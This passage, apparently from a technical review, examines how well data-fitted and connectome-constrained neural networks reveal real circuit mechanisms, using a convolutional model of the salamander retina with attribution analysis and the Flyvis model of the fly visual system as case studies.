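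Other results suggest that success depends on such conditions. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (2025) compares the weights inside more general models of neural activity with the wiring of the simulated circuits that produced the data, and reports only modest agreement. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) addresses the missing-neuron problem with a graph network that includes auxiliary nodes for unrecorded cells. A long feedforward chain would be a good test of this method, given what happened when Qian and colleagues added hidden units.

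### What a pass or a failure implies for a real circuit

A method can fail on a simulated system because it fails to use information in the data or because the data do not contain the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when the second applies. They define a distance $D^*$, the information that each trial of the best available experiment gives for separating the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism under which the claim being tested is false. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If it is positive, establishing the claim with error probability $\alpha$ takes at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

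The simplest example compares a recurrent network with a feedforward chain, built so that at a given delay their outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input. Experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct mechanism in about 17 trials. In another network, with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length depend only on the product of the two units' reliabilities, so they can't distinguish mechanisms with the same product. Directly setting one of the hidden units a single time is enough to distinguish them. In an animal, recording the same cells for longer may therefore add nothing, while one well-chosen perturbation may identify the mechanism.

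When a method fails under conditions easier than any real experiment, the failure usually counts against using it in animals too, unless the simulated system breaks an assumption that the real one meets. That is the usual objection to the microprocessor test. Qian's result is harder to dismiss on these grounds because feedforward chains are a serious hypothesis about real integrators. A researcher could still defend a line attractor found by fitting, but would need separate evidence to rule out a feedforward chain, such as an experiment that pushes the activity off course and checks whether it returns.

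Passing a known-answer test is informative only if the method could have failed it. Fitting a low-dimensional model gives the same answer for the chain as for a line attractor, so getting the line attractor right doesn't show that the method can tell the two apart. A useful test therefore includes rival mechanisms that produce similar activity, and it scores the quantity that the eventual claim will be about. For Zang and colleagues, that quantity was the gates' dynamics, not their values.

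Passing such a test shows only that a method works under the conditions of the test. Results from the graph networks show that activity can determine wiring and cell properties when every neuron is recorded, the inputs are known or simple enough to infer, and the model's equations have the right form. Most recordings from cortex meet none of these conditions. The fly's visual system comes closer, because its connectome is available and the experimenter controls the stimulus, but nobody has recorded the voltage of all its neurons at once.

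## Networks fitted to the retina and checked against neurons they never saw

The retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye, suits this kind of research better than most circuits. An experimenter can remove it from the eye, project any image onto it, record its output with an array of electrodes and insert a fine electrode into the cells between its input and output. A group at Stanford fitted a network to the retina's output alone, compared the network's internal units with cells from other retinas, and used attribution to propose which cells produce particular responses. Drug experiments by other laboratories, most done before the network was built and one after, provide evidence about those proposals.

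Photoreceptors convert light into electrical signals and pass them to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells. The ganglion cells send spikes down the optic nerve to the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways across the retina, and most amacrine cells inhibit their targets. Bipolar, horizontal and amacrine cells are called interneurons. Many retinal cells are either ON cells, which respond when the light brightens, or OFF cells, which respond when it dims.

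Hand-built models of this circuit already explain a lot. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, describes the usual one, in which a ganglion cell at position $x$ adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells:

$$G(x,t)=\sum_i\sum_{x'} w_i(x'-x)\,N_i\big(B_i(x',t)\big)$$

Here $B_i(x',t)$ is the signal in a bipolar cell of type $i$ at position $x'$, computed by applying a fixed filter to the recent stimulus. The function $N_i$ is usually a rectifier, which passes only signals above a threshold, and $w_i$ is the strength of the connection. Horizontal and amacrine cells are often represented only in the shape of the filter, though modellers can add an explicit term for amacrine inhibition. Without $N_i$ the sum would reduce to a single linear filter. Because $N_i$ is nonlinear, a model with enough parallel pathways can approximate any function of the stimulus in space and time. An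 accurate fit to ganglion cells is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right pathways, and researchers have to check its internal components separately.

### Fitting the ganglion cells

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, recorded ganglion cells from the retinas of larval tiger salamanders during a 50-minute sequence of natural images. The image changed every second and jittered in between, as an image on the retina does when the eye makes small movements. They then trained a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, to predict the cells' firing rates. This report calls such a model a data-fitted network. It is similar to the digital twins of cortex, but smaller.

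The network has three layers because the retina has three stages of strong rectification: the output synapses of bipolar cells, the output synapses of amacrine cells, and spike generation in ganglion cells. The first layer has eight model cell types, each a filter over space and the previous 400 ms, repeated across the visual field. The second layer has eight more types, whose filters cover only space. Each ganglion cell in the third layer takes a weighted sum of all the units in the second. Adding more layers did not improve the predictions, and eight types per layer was the smallest number that came close to the best performance.

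Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the network with two simpler models on a minute of images kept out of training. A linear-nonlinear (LN) model has one filter followed by a threshold, and a generalised linear model adds feedback from the cell's own recent spikes. The network predicted the cells' responses substantially better than both. Its accuracy approached the cells' reliability, measured as the correlation between each cell's average response over one set of repeats and its average over another.

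That reliability underestimates the noise ceiling. If two averages with independent noise correlate at 0.64, a model that predicted the true mean rate exactly would correlate at $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ with either of them. There were only 5 to 10 repeats, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that more repeats would raise the limit. The sample was also narrow, since 25 of the 26 cells that passed the reliability threshold were of OFF or ON-OFF types and one was an ON cell.

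### Matching model units to recorded interneurons

The network was fitted only to ganglion cells, so interneurons could serve as an independent check. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had voltage recordings of 43 interneurons from other salamander retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. These retinas had been shown white noise, a flickering checkerboard of random squares. The researchers presented the same checkerboard to the network and correlated each interneuron's voltage with the signal of every model unit before its threshold. For each interneuron, they kept the unit with the largest correlation across all 16 model cell types and all positions.

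This comparison is stricter than the usual one in higher visual areas, where researchers predict a neuron's response from a weighted combination of many model units. Such a combination can fit well even if no single unit resembles any neuron.

To get a standard for judging these correlations, Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how well the recorded interneurons matched one another, again taking the best match for each cell. The cells had been at different positions relative to the checkerboard, so the researchers first fitted a small model to each recording to align the cells. The best match between a model unit and a real cell was about as good as the best match between two real cells.

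Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the score. If the correlations between a cell and 16 unrelated units scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest will average about 0.2 in absolute size, and searching over positions pushes it higher. Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because the matches were high and each was concentrated at one place in the model's visual field. The benchmark also uses the best match, chosen from 42 other cells, which makes the comparison fairer. But the benchmark may be too easy to beat. The interneurons came from recordings made for other studies and were mostly OFF cells, and any cell without a partner of its own type in the set would have a poor best match.

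A bigger problem is that the candidates are already related to the cells. The network's first layer contains ON and OFF filters of various speeds, most with a centre and an opposing surround. Efficient coding theories derive filters like these without any recordings, and a varied set of such filters will contain something similar to most bipolar cells. Several cells could also match the same model type, which was unavoidable with 43 cells and 16 types.

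Two further results suggest the matches are more than a by-product of the search. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with very similar units, and the units that best matched real interneurons tended to recur in networks fitted to other retinas. Some of that agreement could come from the shared architecture and stimulus.

Even a perfect match between a unit and a neuron would cover only their responses, not their connections. Some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that each layer represents one class of cell. A model unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, which real interneurons rarely do. Every signal in the network passes through the second layer, while real bipolar cells contact ganglion cells directly.

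### Dividing a response among interneurons

The Stanford group used integrated gradients, the path-averaged form of attribution, to find out which units produce a given response. The method came from work on attributing a network's output to the pixels of an image. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the hidden units of an earlier version of the retina network.

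Let $r=F(s)$ be the firing rate that the network predicts for stimulus $s$, and assume that a uniform grey screen, $s=0$, gives no response. Now scale the stimulus up from grey as $\alpha s$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. A first-layer unit of type $c$ has the signal $z_c = W_c * s + b_c$ before its threshold, where $W_c * s$ is the output of its filter and $b_c$ is a constant. A small step $d\alpha$ changes $z_c$ by $(W_c * s)\,d\alpha$, which changes the firing rate by $\partial F/\partial z_c$ times as much. Adding up the steps gives

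$$r=\sum_c A_c,\qquad A_c=(W_c * s)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_c}\right|_{\alpha s} d\alpha ,$$

with a further sum over positions left out for simplicity. $A_c$ is the interneuron contribution. The first factor is how strongly the stimulus drives the unit. The integral is the unit's effective weight, meaning its average influence on the ganglion cell on the way from grey to the full stimulus. A contribution is positive if the unit raised the firing rate and negative if it lowered it, and together the contributions equal the response exactly.

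In a simple example, two units, $a=\max(0,x)$ and $b=\max(0,x-1)$, feed an output $y=\max(0,\,3a-4b)$, and $x$ rises from 0 to 2. Up to $x=1$ only $a$ is active, and $y$ rises to 3. From there to $x=2$, $a$ adds another 3 while $b$ subtracts 4, so $y$ ends at 2. Over the whole path $a$ contributes $+6$ and $b$ contributes $-4$, which sum to the output. The formula gives the same value for $b$. The drive to $b$, $x-1$, changes by 2 along the path, and its weight is 0 for the first half and $-4$ for the second. The average weight is therefore $-2$, and the product is $-4$.

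Ablating an input can change the output by a different amount than its contribution. Removing $b$ raises the output from 2 to 6, which agrees with its contribution of $-4$. Removing $a$, which has a contribution of 6, lowers the output only from 2 to 0 because the output can't go below zero. A large contribution therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the response would change by that much if an experimenter silenced the cell.

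If $x$ continues to 5, the output falls to zero at $x=4$ and stays there. The two units' contributions are then $+12$ and $-12$. The gradient at $x=5$ is zero, so a method based only on that gradient would assign zero contribution to both units, even though both are strongly active and cancel each other.

The contributions also depend on where the path starts. With $x=1$ as the baseline instead of 0, the contributions at $x=2$ are $+3$ and $-4$, which sum to the change in output, $-1$. Grey is a natural baseline for flashes on a grey screen, but others are possible.

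Tanaka and colleagues used the contributions to shrink the network. The first layer has 8 types at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units. When the whole screen flashes, all units of one type receive the same drive, so eight contributions are enough, one per type. For a moving bar, averaging along the bar leaves 288 contributions. As their circuit hypothesis, they built a small network from only the types with large contributions, with the effective weights as its connections.

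### Extracted mechanisms, older models and drugs

Physiologists had already studied several responses of ganglion cells to artificial stimuli. The network reproduced many of them after training only on natural images, so Tanaka and colleagues could compare its mechanisms with explanations that others had reached by experiment.

One such response is latency coding, in which a stronger stimulus makes a ganglion cell fire sooner. In the network of Tanaka and colleagues, a sudden dimming first produces fast excitation through an OFF pathway and then slower inhibition through an ON pathway. Stronger dimming produces more inhibition, which cuts off the excitation sooner, so the response peaks earlier. Gollisch and Meister had proposed a similar two-pathway model, and drug experiments had indicated that both pathways were involved.

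In 2023, Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead found growing inhibition within each of the ON and OFF pathways, so either pathway could produce latency coding by itself. They pointed out that in the older drug data, blocking the ON pathway had left latency coding in the OFF pathway intact. Their explanation fits that result better than the 2019 explanation does, but Tanaka and colleagues had also described their mechanism as consistent with all the existing experimental facts. Consistency with earlier work is evidently a loose test, since two analyses of closely related networks met it while proposing different circuits.

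Motion reversal gives a firmer result. When a moving bar suddenly reverses near a ganglion cell, the cell fires a burst at a fixed delay after the turn, whether or not the bar has returned to the centre of the cell's receptive field, the region it responds to. An LN model reproduces the cell's response to the bar's first pass but not the burst. Tanaka and colleagues traced the burst to a model cell type whose effective weights quickly change sign after the turn, so that signals that would otherwise cancel add up. A second type supplies inhibition that is stronger when the bar turns farther away. This cuts off a response that would have come late and keeps the delay constant. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that delayed inhibition cuts off the response. Both papers describe the mechanism as qualitatively consistent with a model that Chen and colleagues built by hand in 2014 from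 ON and OFF bipolar pathways. This agreement is some evidence for the mechanism because the network never received a moving bar in training, but nobody checked the mechanism against the timing of inhibition in a real cell.

The omitted stimulus response had no accepted explanation. If the screen flashes regularly and then stops, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time of the missing flash. The delay between the last flash and the burst grows with the interval between flashes, so the retina must keep some trace of the rhythm. Experiments with drugs had shown that the response needs ON bipolar cells. Two hand-built models were available:

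- Gao and colleagues proposed that bipolar cells oscillate at a period that adapts to the flashes, but later recordings from bipolar cells found no such adaptation.
- Werner and colleagues combined an ON and an OFF pathway, which moves the start of the burst with the flash interval but not its peak.

The network's peak did move with the rhythm of the flashes. In the reduced network of Tanaka and colleagues, an OFF type produces the small responses during the flashes and two ON types produce the burst. One ON type has a filter that peaks early and has a long tail, so it sums several flashes and is active mainly when they come quickly. The other type's filter peaks late, and it responds only to the last flash, so its contribution hardly changes with the rhythm. The burst therefore comes earlier after rapid flashes, when the early type contributes, than after slow flashes, when it comes mainly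 from the late type.

The published circuit also changed here. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe two OFF types and one ON type with a biphasic filter, which changes sign over time. The balance between one of the OFF types and the ON type shifts the burst. A reduced network with three pathways reproduced the main features of the response. Tanaka and colleagues had suggested comparing networks with different starting points, architectures and recordings, hoping that the essential mechanism would recur while the details varied. The idea of mixing pathways with different timing did recur, but the cell types an experimenter would need to target did not.

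### A drug test of the omitted stimulus response

*Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses* (Ebert, Buffet and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the closest test of these proposals in living tissue. The researchers recorded mouse retinal ganglion cells with 252 electrodes while presenting trains of 12 dark flashes at 6 to 16 per second. Of 143 ON cells that responded when a train ended, 40 also shifted their response with the flash interval.

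The measure was the slope of the delay between the last flash and the response, plotted against the interval between flashes. A slope of 1 means the response comes at a constant delay after the missing flash was due. Going from 16 to 6 flashes per second lengthens the interval by about 104 ms, so a cell with a slope of 1 should take about 104 ms longer to respond after the last flash.

Ebert and colleagues then added strychnine, which blocks glycine, a transmitter that certain classes of amacrine cell use in the retina. The burst still occurred, but in the 12 cells analysed the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07, so the burst's timing shifted by only about 7 ms over the same range. They had selected cells whose slope was at least 0.7 before the drug, which makes some decline likely on a second measurement, but not one this large.

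This is difficult to reconcile with the 2019 mechanism, in which the shift comes from two excitatory ON pathways and needs no amacrine inhibition. Ebert and colleagues proposed instead that an OFF amacrine cell inhibits the ganglion cell during the dark flashes and delays its burst. The inhibitory synapse weakens with use because it runs low on transmitter. In their model, rapid flashes reduced the inhibition by about 30% and slow ones by about 10%, so the burst came later after slow trains. When they held the synapse's strength constant in the model, the slope dropped to 0.31.

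Ebert and colleagues tuned the synapse by hand to obtain a slope near 1, so the correct slope is not evidence for the model. Its predictions about shorter trains are better evidence. With 5 flashes instead of 12, the model's slope fell from 1.13 to 0.63. In the recordings the slope also fell, but by less, from 0.84 to 0.69, and the delays at individual flash rates did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. They also had no way to stop the synapse weakening without changing its strength, so the weakening remains an inference. Strychnine in the bath acts on the whole retina, not only on this synapse.

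The Stanford network could not have learned this mechanism, because its connections have fixed strengths and its memory is limited to the 400 ms covered by its first-layer filters, which is two or three flashes at 6 flashes per second. It still reproduced the behaviour, with slopes centred near 1 across its model ganglion cells. This is an example of degeneracy, because either a mixture of fixed filters or a synapse that weakens with use can make the burst follow the rhythm.

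Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, cite the case as an example of a deep network that reproduces a phenomenon but gives a misleading mechanism for it. Marre was also an author of the mouse study. "Misleading" may be too strong for the salamander, where earlier experiments found that blocking amacrine inhibition did not abolish the omitted stimulus response. Those experiments did not test whether the response still shifted with the flash interval, so testing salamander retina with strychnine at several flash rates would settle much of the question.

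Ebert and colleagues suggest a milder reading, that the network's units mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. This is plausible because the hand-built models Meister describes also absorb much of the amacrine cells' effect into the bipolar filter. If so, the network could correctly represent which filtered signals reach the ganglion cell even though its units are a poor guide to which cells to silence. The matching test would not have revealed this mixing, since both bipolar and amacrine cells resembled first-layer units.

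### Responses that depend on the training stimulus

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a second set of networks on the same retinas' responses to white noise. These networks showed no omitted stimulus response, and they lacked the biphasic ON type that helps produce it in the networks trained on natural images. Their latency coding was much weaker, and unlike real ganglion cells, they did not become less sensitive at high contrast. Other phenomena were less affected. For example, frequency doubling, in which a cell responds twice in every cycle of a reversing pattern, was about as strong in both sets of networks.

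A possible reason is that training on white noise gave the optimiser little information about how the circuit behaves in most of its states. Maheswaranathan and colleagues grouped the patterns of first-layer contributions over time into four clusters. White noise mainly produced patterns from one cluster, while natural images produced patterns from a broader range.

Some ganglion cells respond when an object moves differently from its background but stay quiet when the whole scene moves, as it does when the eye moves. The network trained on natural images did not reproduce this object motion sensitivity. The jittering images always moved as a whole, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the training set had never engaged the computation. New networks that they trained on the retina's responses to movies of swimming fish did show the effect, to a similar degree as real cells.

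They could diagnose this failure because physiologists already knew about object motion sensitivity. If the training stimulus did not engage a computation that nobody had described, the network would lack it and nobody would notice. Testing on held-out images of the same kind would not reveal the gap, because those images would not engage the computation either.

Architecture has a similar influence. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes via convolutional recurrent neural networks* compared a purely convolutional network with one that also had recurrent connections. The recurrent network predicted the retina's responses to movies better. Its first-layer filters were also closer in shape to the subunits of the reference model, so an attribution analysis of the two networks would start from different units.

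### From single units to groups and paths

Newer methods go beyond describing interneuron contributions one layer at a time. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on contributions instead of activity. Each feature it finds is a group of model cell types that tend to drive the output together. They applied it to a retina network with eight cell types in each hidden layer, and grouped the model ganglion cells by the features that drove them. The first and second layers gave very similar groupings. When several features were active at once, a ganglion cell's receptive field changed with the combination, ranging from centre-surround to oriented or textured patterns.

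Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the response among complete paths from input to output. Their network of mouse ganglion cells has 16 types in each hidden layer, so 256 pairs of types connect the stimulus to each ganglion cell. The 16 paths through one first-layer type sum to that type's interneuron contribution. Some paths through a single type were excitatory and others inhibitory, so they partly cancelled, much as $a$ and $b$ do in the small example at $x=5$. In one example cell, inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked, which suggests that they sharpen the burst. Three of the 256 paths alone reproduced that cell's receptive field at one moment with a correlation of 0.95.

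The extra detail makes the network harder to link to real cells. The network's prediction for that cell correlated at 0.57 with its recorded firing rate, so the paths explain the network's output more completely than the cell's. One cell type in the network can also send both excitation and inhibition, so an experimenter looking for an "inhibitory path" in tissue might need to find two cell types where the network has one.

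Researchers have also extended the Stanford approach from ganglion cells to amacrine cells. The 2024 preprint *Classification and analysis of retinal interneurons by computational structure under natural scenes* reports optical recordings of mouse amacrine cells during natural scenes and a two-layer network fitted to them. The network's internal units represent the bipolar cells that provide input to the amacrine cells. The researchers calculated which model units had produced each response and grouped the amacrine cells by these inputs rather than by the responses themselves. They found about seven groups, which they call a conservative count. Each group drew on a distributed mixture of inputs, with no dedicated set of its own.

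If that result is right, an amacrine cell of a given type should receive synapses from several types of bipolar cell, in proportions that differ between the groups. An electron-microscope reconstruction of the mouse retina could check which bipolar types connect to which amacrine cells, and silencing one bipolar type at a time could show whether those connections matter during natural scenes. Neither the preprint nor Melander and colleagues went beyond such predictions, and Liu and colleagues tested their paths only inside the network.

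## Networks built from the fly's wiring diagram and checked against published recordings

The Stanford group fitted a network to the retina's output and then looked for cells that resembled its units. In Flyvis, the model of the fly's visual system mentioned in earlier sections, every unit represents a neuron of a known type before training begins, so researchers can compare its activity directly with recordings from that type. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model on a visual task without using any recordings, so they could test it against published recordings from the fly.

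### Building the model from partial maps

A fly's eye is a grid of facets, each with its own photoreceptors. In the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye, each facet has a matching column of cells, and many cell types appear once in every column. This regularity let Lappalainen and colleagues build a model of the central visual field from incomplete wiring data. The two electron-microscope reconstructions they used contained 1,801 neurons in total. Annotators had already placed 830 of these in columns by hand, and an algorithm placed others using the pattern of their synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues then estimated the average number of synapses from each cell type to every other type, at each distance and direction between columns, and repeated the pattern across 721 columns. The resulting model has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

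Each model neuron $i$ has a voltage $V_i$ that obeys

$$\tau_{t_i}\dot V_i=-V_i+\sum_j \alpha_{t_i t_j}\,\sigma_{t_i t_j}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j)+V^{\text{rest}}_{t_i}+e_i .$$

Here $t_i$ is the neuron's type, and $e_i$ is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive. The function $f$ passes positive voltages and blocks negative ones, which roughly describes how transmitter release depends on voltage. The number of synapses $N_{ij}$ comes from the connectome. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ for excitation and $-1$ for inhibition, and for most cell types it comes from measurements of which transmitter and receptor genes the cells express. Training does not change $N_{ij}$ or $\sigma$.

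Training sets the other three quantities. Each cell type has its own time constant $\tau$ and its own resting potential $V^{\text{rest}}$, which determines how much input a cell needs before it releases transmitter. The model treats the two ends of CT1, a very large cell, as separate types. Each connected pair of types has its own $\alpha$, the strength of a single synapse. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore twice as strong as five, but five from an Mi1 cell may be stronger or weaker than five from a Tm3 cell.

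Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how much each assumption reduces the number of parameters. A free weight between every pair of neurons would give about 2.2 billion parameters. Using the same weights in every column reduces this to about 3 million, and limiting connections to a radius of five columns leaves about 385,000. Allowing only the 604 pairs of cell types that are connected in the connectome leaves about 55,000. Taking relative strengths from synapse counts leaves one factor for each of the 604 pairs, and the time constants and resting potentials bring the total to 734.

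Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving. They used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true optic flow is available. A decoder converted the activity of 34 types of unit into an estimate of the flow. Its 7,427 parameters are not included in the figure of 734. The decoder received only the activity at a single instant, so the modelled neurons had to make the comparison between moments that detecting motion requires.

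### Agreement with 26 studies

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model and compared their responses with measurements from 26 published studies. To test whether a cell prefers light or dark, they simulated flashes on a grey background and calculated

$$\text{FRI}=\frac{r_{\text{ON}}-r_{\text{OFF}}}{r_{\text{ON}}+r_{\text{OFF}}},$$

where $r$ measures how far the voltage rises for a bright or a dark flash. The index is positive for ON cells and negative for OFF cells. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median across the 50 networks was correct for all of them. The network with the best task performance was correct for 30.

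They then simulated bright and dark edges moving in 12 directions. As in the fly, T4 was selective for the direction of bright edges and T5 for that of dark edges, while the nine cell types that supply their main inputs were not direction-selective. Asymmetric wiring alone did not determine which cell types the networks predicted to be direction-selective. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 cell types receive asymmetric input from several columns, which a cell needs to compute direction from non-selective inputs, but the ensemble predicted direction selectivity for only 12 of them.

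The model got some details wrong. Tm4, an input to T5, should respond to dark flashes, but the model has it depolarising to bright ones. Later comparisons of similar models with recordings have also been mixed. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a preprint in which Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that connectome-based simulations largely predict whether a neuron prefers light or dark, but do not always match recordings.

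### What the task and the wiring each contribute

Training contributed little to the model's 32 correct light and dark preferences. Lappalainen and colleagues also tested networks with the real wiring and random values for the 734 parameters, training only the decoder, and these predicted the preferences accurately too. This is probably because a cell's preference depends mainly on how many inhibitory synapses a signal crosses on its way from the photoreceptors, which the signs of the connections already determine.

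Direction selectivity did depend on training. The table shows how accurate the predictions were when Lappalainen and colleagues removed the task or let training determine parts of the wiring.

| Version of the model | Light or dark preference | Direction selectivity of T4 and T5 | Preferred direction of each subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on optic flow | accurate | accurate | accurate |
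| Full wiring, random parameters | accurate | poor | poor |
| Training sets the synapse counts | accurate | accurate | poor |
| Training sets the signs | poor | accurate | poor |
| Only the connected pairs of types and the signs | accurate | poor | poor |
| Only the connected pairs of types | poor | poor | poor |

A network must be built with the connections between individual cells, not just between cell types, to produce direction-selective cells. It needs the full wiring to give each subtype the correct preferred direction. Training on the task probably cannot determine these directions because the decoder learns what each cell type signals. If T4c preferred downward motion instead of upward, the decoder could learn to interpret its activity accordingly and perform just as well.

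Lappalainen and colleagues added several of these controls because referees asked for them. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee asked how much depended on the choice of task. Lappalainen and colleagues trained another ensemble to reproduce its own visual input, which requires no comparison over time, and it predicted the cells' tuning no better than random parameters did. Another referee pointed out that few brain areas have such a complete catalogue of cell types. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not worsen the predictions, but merging all the cells into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed types made them about as poor as those with random parameters.

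The version constrained only by which cell types connect had 11,593 free parameters and estimated optic flow marginally better than the full model. A conventional convolutional network with more than 414,000 parameters did much better. But the full connectome constraints made the model much better at predicting neural responses.

One referee asked for a comparison with an artificial network that shares the connectome's sparseness and general statistics but has different connections. Lappalainen and colleagues met this request only partly, because the controls in the table free some details of the fly's wiring without replacing it with another wiring. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) takes up a similar comparison for learning efficiency. Dhiman considers a control weak if the random network matches only the connectome's overall counts and both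 networks start from a checkpoint trained with the connectome. A stricter control rewires the connections while keeping the number that each node has. Such a control could show whether the particular wiring helps a network learn, but testing whether it helps predict neurons would still require comparison with recordings.

### Fifty networks and three kinds of T4 cell

Lappalainen and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks because the connectome and the task might allow more than one set of parameters. They treat agreement among the networks as a measure of confidence, including for the 33 unit types whose preference for light or dark nobody had established. Where the networks disagree, their different solutions are competing hypotheses about the circuit.

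The main example is T4c, a cell that prefers upward motion in the fly. The 50 networks formed three clusters when grouped by T4c's responses to film clips. T4c preferred upward motion in one cluster, downward motion in another, and had no preferred direction in the third. The two selective clusters differed in their Mi4 and Mi9 cells, which inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell, and the networks with upward tuning had the same arrangement.

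In those networks, as in the account of Groschner and colleagues, Mi4's inhibition arrives too late to stop the response to a bright edge moving upward. If Mi4 and Mi9 swap preferences, a bright edge evokes inhibition from the opposite side, which reverses the detector's preferred direction.

A referee objected that choosing the realistic networks therefore still required recordings, so the connectome and the task were not enough to predict the mechanism. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed that the two constraints would rarely identify a unique model. They replied that the ensemble had at least reduced the possibilities to a few, and that the cluster with the correct, upward tuning also had the lowest average task error (5.297, compared with 5.316 for downward tuning and 5.357 for no tuning). Across all 50 networks, those that performed the task better also tended to have more realistic direction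 selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs ($r=0.60$).

Agreement within an ensemble is a limited measure of confidence, because all the networks share the same simplified neurons, wiring errors and task, and so can give the same wrong answer. It is also unclear how widely training explored the possible solutions. According to the published methods, all 50 networks started from the same parameter values, but the reply to the referees describes random starting points. If they did start from the same values, they differ only because of randomness in training, such as the order of the film clips, and training may have missed solutions further away.

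Individual networks are also less accurate than the ensemble's summary suggests. Dhawan checked the preferred directions of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 released networks, and only 190 of the 400 matched the fly's. T4 matched in 115 of 200 cases and T5 in 75 of 200, while choosing at random among four directions would give about 50 for each. In the ten networks that the release ranks best, 51 of 80 cases matched.

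### Why T5 is less accurate than T4

The referees had already raised concerns about T5 because in many of the networks it responded to moving bright edges, which the real cell does not. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that T5 was more often and more strongly selective for dark edges, and that its response to bright edges became very weak once they kept only networks with the correct contrast and direction tuning. Choosing networks by their tuning again depends on recordings.

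The referee who had raised the problem suggested that, because the decoder relied mainly on T4 to estimate optic flow, training might tune T4 well and leave T5 only loosely constrained. Removing T4 from the decoder would test this, but the reply does not include that experiment, and the referee was still asking for an explanation in the final round.

The wiring data are another possible cause. The reconstruction did not fully capture the offset in the connections from Tm9 to T5 that an earlier study reported. Lappalainen and colleagues replaced those connections with a smooth patch at the published position, scaled to the published number of synapses. Because the model's explanation of T5 relies partly on excitation from Tm9, its T5 results are a weaker test of automatic wiring reconstruction than its T4 results.

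### The mechanism in the model and in the fly

Apart from the timing of Mi4's inhibition, Lappalainen and colleagues found that T4 cells with the same preferred direction excite one another, which strengthens their response when a large part of the scene moves together. Earlier work had largely overlooked this influence.

Physiologists disagree about whether T4 cells amplify responses to motion in the preferred direction or only suppress responses to motion in the null direction. To test this, experimenters compare the response to a moving bar with the sum of the responses to still bars flashed at each position. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated this experiment and found suppression without amplification. This agrees with voltage recordings by Gruntman and colleagues, but several other studies, many of which used calcium imaging, found amplification.

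The model's equation makes that result less informative than it seems. Each input adds to or subtracts from the T4 voltage, and no input can change how strongly the cell responds to another. In real T4 cells, Groschner and colleagues found that a pause in Mi9's inhibition enlarges the effect of excitation. This mechanism cannot occur in flyvis, so no analysis of the model could have discovered it. Lappalainen and colleagues list synapses that work this way among the features their model omits.

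At the referees' request, Lappalainen and colleagues also simulated silencing in the networks with the correct T4c tuning and compared the results to an experiment by Strother and colleagues. In both the model and the fly, silencing Mi1 abolished T4c's response, silencing Tm3 reduced it, and silencing Mi9 had no effect. T4c still responded in both when Mi4 was silenced, but the model's response lasted too long. The agreement over Mi9 is weaker evidence than it appears, because Groschner and colleagues found that depleting the channel through which Mi9 acts affected T4's tuning.

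### Predictions for cells that nobody had recorded

The ensemble suggests that five more cell types, TmY3, TmY4, TmY5a, TmY13 and TmY18, may respond selectively to moving bright edges. TmY4 and TmY18 receive input from T4 and could inherit its tuning. TmY3 receives no input from any known motion-selective cell, so if the prediction is right, it computes direction by itself, in parallel with T4 and T5.

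Lappalainen and colleagues found that the networks' predictions for TmY3 fell into four clusters. In one, TmY3 preferred bright edges moving from front to back or downward. In another, it preferred motion from back to front, and in the remaining two it was not direction-selective. They favoured the first cluster because it had the lowest task error and was the only one that gave all of TmY3's main inputs the correct light or dark preference. In this cluster, Mi4 and another inhibitory cell suppress TmY3's response to motion in the null direction, much as Mi4 does for T4.

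Two referees asked for recordings from TmY3. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that their laboratories were computational and that the comparison with 26 studies was already a substantial test. They added that Michael Reiser, a colleague at the Janelia Research Campus, had told them of unpublished work hinting at motion selectivity in TmY3, although the full picture was more complex.

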